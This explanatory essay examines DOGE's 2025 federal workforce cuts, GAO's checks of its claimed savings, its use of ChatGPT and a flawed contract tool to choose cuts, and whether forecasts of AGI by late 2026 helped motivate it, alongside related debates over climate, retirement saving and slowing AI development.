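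The staffing figures below come from GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The total covers 22 large agencies and excludes USAID, the foreign aid agency, which did not answer GAO's request for data.

| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | 4,895 | 258 | −95% |
| Department of Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −46% |
| National Science Foundation | 1,719 | 1,161 | −32% |
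| Treasury (including the tax service) | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26% |
| Social Security Administration | 57,952 | 49,988 | −14% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −1% |
| Total for 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11% |

About 378,000 people left the 22 agencies during the year, and the agencies hired about 127,000. Only 2 per cent of the departures were formal layoffs, while 83 per cent were resignations or retirements. These included about 129,000 people who accepted "deferred resignation", which let them stop working but draw their salaries until the end of September. Some of the others would have retired anyway, so DOGE did not cause every departure. But with so few layoffs, an office's losses depended largely on which staff chose to leave, and little on whether software could do their work.

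Courts and Congress resisted some of the cuts. Two federal courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate recently hired staff, though higher courts suspended the orders. In November 2025, Congress cancelled the layoff notices that agencies had issued since 1 October and barred new ones until the end of January.

### The AI tools

DOGE's best-documented use of AI was in cutting grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholars, writers and museums. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, the lead DOGE staff admitted under questioning that they had used ChatGPT to search for grants with any connection to diversity, equity and inclusion. They then used its answers to choose which grants to end. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* adds that two of them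 came from the technology industry and, in the judge's view, understood little about the grants.

The cancelled grants were worth more than 100 million dollars. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that a federal judge in New York ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She found that the government had discriminated against particular viewpoints. A more accurate model would not have prevented this discrimination, because it would only have identified the disfavoured grants more reliably.

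In June 2025, ProPublica reported on another tool, which a DOGE engineer wrote to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. It read only the first few pages of each contract and valued many at $34 million, when some were worth about $34,000. In a passage that Farrell reprints at Programmable Mutter, Farrell and Shalizi say that DOGE also tried language models and AI agents on open-ended tasks, "often very badly".

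In the humanities and veterans cases, DOGE used AI to decide what to cut, not to do the work of the people who left. This required nothing close to AGI, and it provides little evidence of how well AI could serve an agency that wanted to use it carefully. *AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) criticises DOGE for avoiding transparency rules and leaving it unclear for months who was answerable for its actions, and insists that the technology is separable from the people who use it.

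### What DOGE claimed to save

Musk promised to cut spending by 2 trillion dollars. DOGE eventually claimed savings of 215 billion on its website, about 3 per cent of one year's federal budget. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examines the 110 billion that DOGE attributed to contracts, grants and leases.

DOGE said it calculated the saving from cancelling a contract by subtracting the money already committed from the contract's ceiling, the most the government could spend under it. If an agency had committed 30 million dollars under a contract with a 100 million dollar ceiling and expected to need 20 million more, cancelling it would save at most 20 million, but DOGE's method would report 70 million. The method also ignores the cost of settling with the contractor. GAO could confirm the use of this method for only 27.5 per cent of the contract savings that DOGE claimed.

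DOGE claimed savings of 61 billion dollars on contracts, but 27.4 billion of that came from contracts that had not been terminated, although agencies had reduced some of these in other ways. GAO could not verify the method behind 96 per cent of the savings claimed on grants, which does not mean that the savings were false. Of the 264 leases on the list, 108 were already being terminated when DOGE began.

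GAO also examined 21 contracts and found that agencies had released 77.8 million dollars from them. DOGE had claimed savings of more than 5.7 billion dollars on two of the 21. One of those claims was 1.7 billion dollars for computer support at military clinics, a contract DOGE had agreed to leave alone after officials explained what it did. DOGE also claimed 28 million dollars from a contract for financial software, but the Air Force then extended that contract by six months and gave the same company a new one, without competition, for 27.4 million. DOGE missed at least one real saving, about 50 million dollars that the health department gave back from an expiring Covid testing contract. The sample is too small to represent all the contracts, and some of the lower ceilings may still prevent spending later.

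Total federal spending rose over the following year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the Partnership for Public Service, which campaigns for a strong civil service, that the administration's cuts cost the economy more than $165 billion. That estimate includes severance pay, legal bills and rehiring, but also the benefits that cancelled grants might have produced, which are hard to measure. So neither DOGE's figure nor its critics' reliably measures the net result.

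Neither figure includes the most serious losses. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites an earlier Washington Post investigation that found children in Congo had died waiting for medicine after the cuts to US aid. Musk denies that any child died.

### Rehiring and the end of DOGE

Agencies soon wanted to replace some of the staff they had lost. The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026) reports that the health department, which laid off about 10,000 people in 2025, aimed to hire 12,000 in 2026. The tax service had lost more than a quarter of its staff and received permission to hire 8,000 quickly, and the Energy Department was rushing to find experts on nuclear waste. Nobody knows how many former employees returned to government, because the records available to GAO did not separate them from other new staff.

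Musk left in May 2025. In November, the government's personnel chief told Reuters DOGE "doesn't exist", though he later said its principles were alive and well. The temporary organisation expired on schedule in July 2026, but the order sets no end date for the wider US DOGE Service. Nearly two dozen people whom DOGE had hired or vetted were still in government, and several were redesigning official websites.

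Bogardus and Waldman (2026) report in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* that the White House budget director said there would be no closing report. He thought DOGE had made important strides. Musk called it "a little bit successful" but said he would not do it again.

### Was AGI among the motives?

The most direct evidence is a conversation Farrell had with a person close to DOGE, after Trump had announced the project but before it was properly under way. Farrell suggested that tearing out the government's ability to make decisions would harm America's ability to act in the world. The person's answer, slightly paraphrased, was "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026." Farrell does not name the person, who had no formal position at DOGE.

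The remark explains why somebody might not worry about losing experts, but not why he wanted to dismiss them. Similarly, a man who already wants to sell his car may be glad to hear that a railway station will open nearby, even if the station had nothing to do with his decision.

The journalist Ezra Klein described a similar attitude in March 2025, when he interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former Biden White House adviser on AI. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, Klein spoke of a general feeling that superintelligent AI might be close, and that the government would therefore have to be taken apart and rebuilt for it. This suggests that Farrell's acquaintance was not alone. But a general feeling is weak evidence about particular decisions, because we can't tell from it which officials shared it or what they would have done without it.

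Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper on AGI and public administration with Bullock, gave the most developed argument for DOGE on technological grounds. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing* (2025), he recalls that as a young libertarian he distrusted shrinking government by depriving it of money, because he thought voters would still want the services and governments would end up spending more to make up for the inefficiency. He wanted to use software to improve core services first, which would make room for private platforms to take over much of what the state does, as Uber had done with regulated taxis. He saw DOGE as this strategy finally coming to fruition.

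The opening of the essay, as the foundation published it, does not mention AGI, and better software short of AGI could start the process Hammond describes. His warning also fits much of what DOGE did, since agencies lost staff before they had better systems and some then had to hire again. Hammond supported DOGE from outside, so his essay shows how a thoughtful person could defend it, not what its staff were thinking.

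Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. This probably affected how he saw the civil service, but his methods were older than the prediction. When he took over Twitter in 2022, he sent its employees a message headed "Fork in the Road", and in January 2025 more than two million federal workers received a similar one. Don Kettl, a scholar of public administration whom Bogardus and Waldman interviewed, calls this the Musk tradition of ravaging an organisation and rebuilding as necessary.

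There were other motives, and they explain more of the record:

- **Saving money.** Trump promised a smaller government with less bureaucracy, and Musk's target of 2 trillion dollars was about spending. Earlier presidents also set up commissions to find waste.
- **Control by the president.** Farrell thinks that the project assumed officials should answer mainly, or even only, to the people at the top. An official who might resist is then a problem even if he is good at his job and no machine could replace him.
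- **Political opposition to particular programmes.** The humanities grants lost their funding because of what they were about.

Farrell adds "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and the writings of the philosopher Nick Land, who imagines machine logic taking over society. He doubts that such ideas influenced everyone involved, and would be "startled" to learn that Russell Vought, the budget director, had been reading them. Farrell and Shalizi claim only that AGI speculation "helped inspire" DOGE, and say it was not the only cause of the cuts, which had many overlapping causes.

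The pattern of the cuts supports their caution. Officials cutting staff to make room for AGI would have had good reason to start with work done entirely on computers, record how experienced staff did it, and set aside money for the replacement. Instead, the heaviest losses fell on an agency that paid for food and medicine abroad. The main method let people choose whether to leave, and Ball found that agencies often could not spend their salary savings on AI. A belief in AGI probably made some people at DOGE less worried about the damage, but there is no good evidence that it determined what they cut.

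### The forecast for late 2026

The forecast that Farrell heard gave a date for AGI, and by December 2026 it had proved wrong in the sense of AGI used here. The best agent still failed at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and robots were further behind. Someone who used "AGI" to mean a system that beats most people at mathematics and programming could say that it had arrived, but those skills alone are not enough to run a benefits office.

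The forecaster was explaining why the government could do without its experts, so the agencies' experience is also relevant. In the year when AGI was supposed to make the positions unnecessary, the tax service was trying to fill 8,000 of them. Governments adopt technology slowly, so their hiring is weak evidence of what AI can do. But the argument still fails, because it required AI to be doing the experts' work by then, not just to be capable of it.

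A missed date for AGI is not evidence that it is impossible or even far away. Agents had become far better at the same freelance projects in little more than a year, so people who expected rapid progress were right about that. A forecast that is a few years too early may still be respectable for an investor or a researcher, but it was a poor basis for dismissing employees whose work could not wait.

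### Climate targets and pensions

Others have used the expectation of AGI to argue against preparing for problems unrelated to AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a conference on AI and energy in October 2024 that the world would not meet its climate goals anyway, because people are not organised to meet them. He said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

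The argument has some merit, because if AI found a much cheaper way to store electricity, the benefit could far exceed the harm from the emissions of the data centres that produced it. But each additional tonne of emissions causes some warming whether or not the world has met its target. The AI Now Institute objects that Schmidt treats climate change as a technical puzzle, when solving it also takes political will, international cooperation and help for people who have lost their homes. AI may help with some of that too, but if people cannot organise themselves to use the clean technology they already have, a better invention will not necessarily change that.

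Musk applied similar reasoning to household savings. On the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast in January 2026, he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because by then it would not matter. He expects AI and robots to make goods and services so abundant that nobody will need savings.

A woman who saved 500 dollars a month for 20 years, at a return of 5 per cent after inflation, would have about 200,000 dollars. If she saves and Musk is right, she has gone without some holidays and restaurant meals. If she doesn't save and he is wrong, she reaches old age without the money and may be unable to earn it. She would need to be very confident in his forecast to take that risk.

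The advice not to save is doubtful even if AGI arrives on time. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, so people who had bought shares would be much better off than people with only their labour to sell. Savings would become unnecessary only if governments or companies shared the gains widely, and Musk's forecast about technology is no reason to assume they would.

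### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute thinks that cases like these follow a common pattern. AGI, it writes, has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. If AGI will cure diseases and repair the climate, the money and electricity spent on reaching it always seem justified. Earlier promoters of technology had to show how their product would solve a problem, but AGI is by definition able to solve it, so its promoters don't have to show how.

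On this account, the promise of AGI also protects the industry from regulation. Governments feel that if one company doesn't build AGI another will, so they do little about the effects existing systems already have on people. The promise attracts investment as well. One agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in commercial rather than scientific terms, as AI able to generate 100 billion dollars in profits.

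The institute supports its scepticism with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars to advance AI in general, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme did not meet its own goals. However, the survey predates most of the progress measured in the 2026 tests, and a failure 40 years ago is weak evidence about systems that millions of people now use at work.

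Hammond would probably reject the suggestion that AGI is mainly a sales pitch. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he says he thinks AGI is "quite near", and that if technological change on that scale is coming, people should by default expect institutions to change just as much. He has drawn uncomfortable conclusions from this forecast, including for the kind of state he would like to see.

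The rapid growth of METR's time horizons also shows that such forecasts are more than marketing, and a company can profit from a claim that is true. But neither point answers the institute's best objection, which is about how people use the forecasts. Even a well-founded forecast of AGI does not establish that a data centre should be exempt from a pollution rule, or that an agency can do without its staff.

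### The same forecast as a reason to slow down

People who expect AGI soon can also conclude that it should be developed more carefully. In July 2026, a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" argued for slowing down. Amodei also called for this in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

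The argument that institutions are disposable started from Amodei's image of a country of geniuses in a data centre, but here he uses the same expectation to ask for more oversight. Musk's position is harder to reconcile with his record, because in 2025 he led a project that removed many of the government's experts, and in 2026 he endorsed a plan that would need experts to inspect AI and negotiate with other countries.

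The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that people who call AI an existential danger help to sell it, because they make it sound all-powerful. Some companies may well benefit in this way, and coordinating the pace of development could also protect the leading ones from competitors. But alongside the warnings of 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and held back one that it had planned to release in October. Releasing that model would have been easier for a firm that only wanted to look powerful.

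Trump rejected the call. Earlier in September he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On the 26th he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His main reason for speed is competition, above all with China. This is a serious reason, because a country that slowed down alone might let a rival take the lead.

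He did not dispute that very powerful AI was coming. On the same day as his vow, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which no court can enforce. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.
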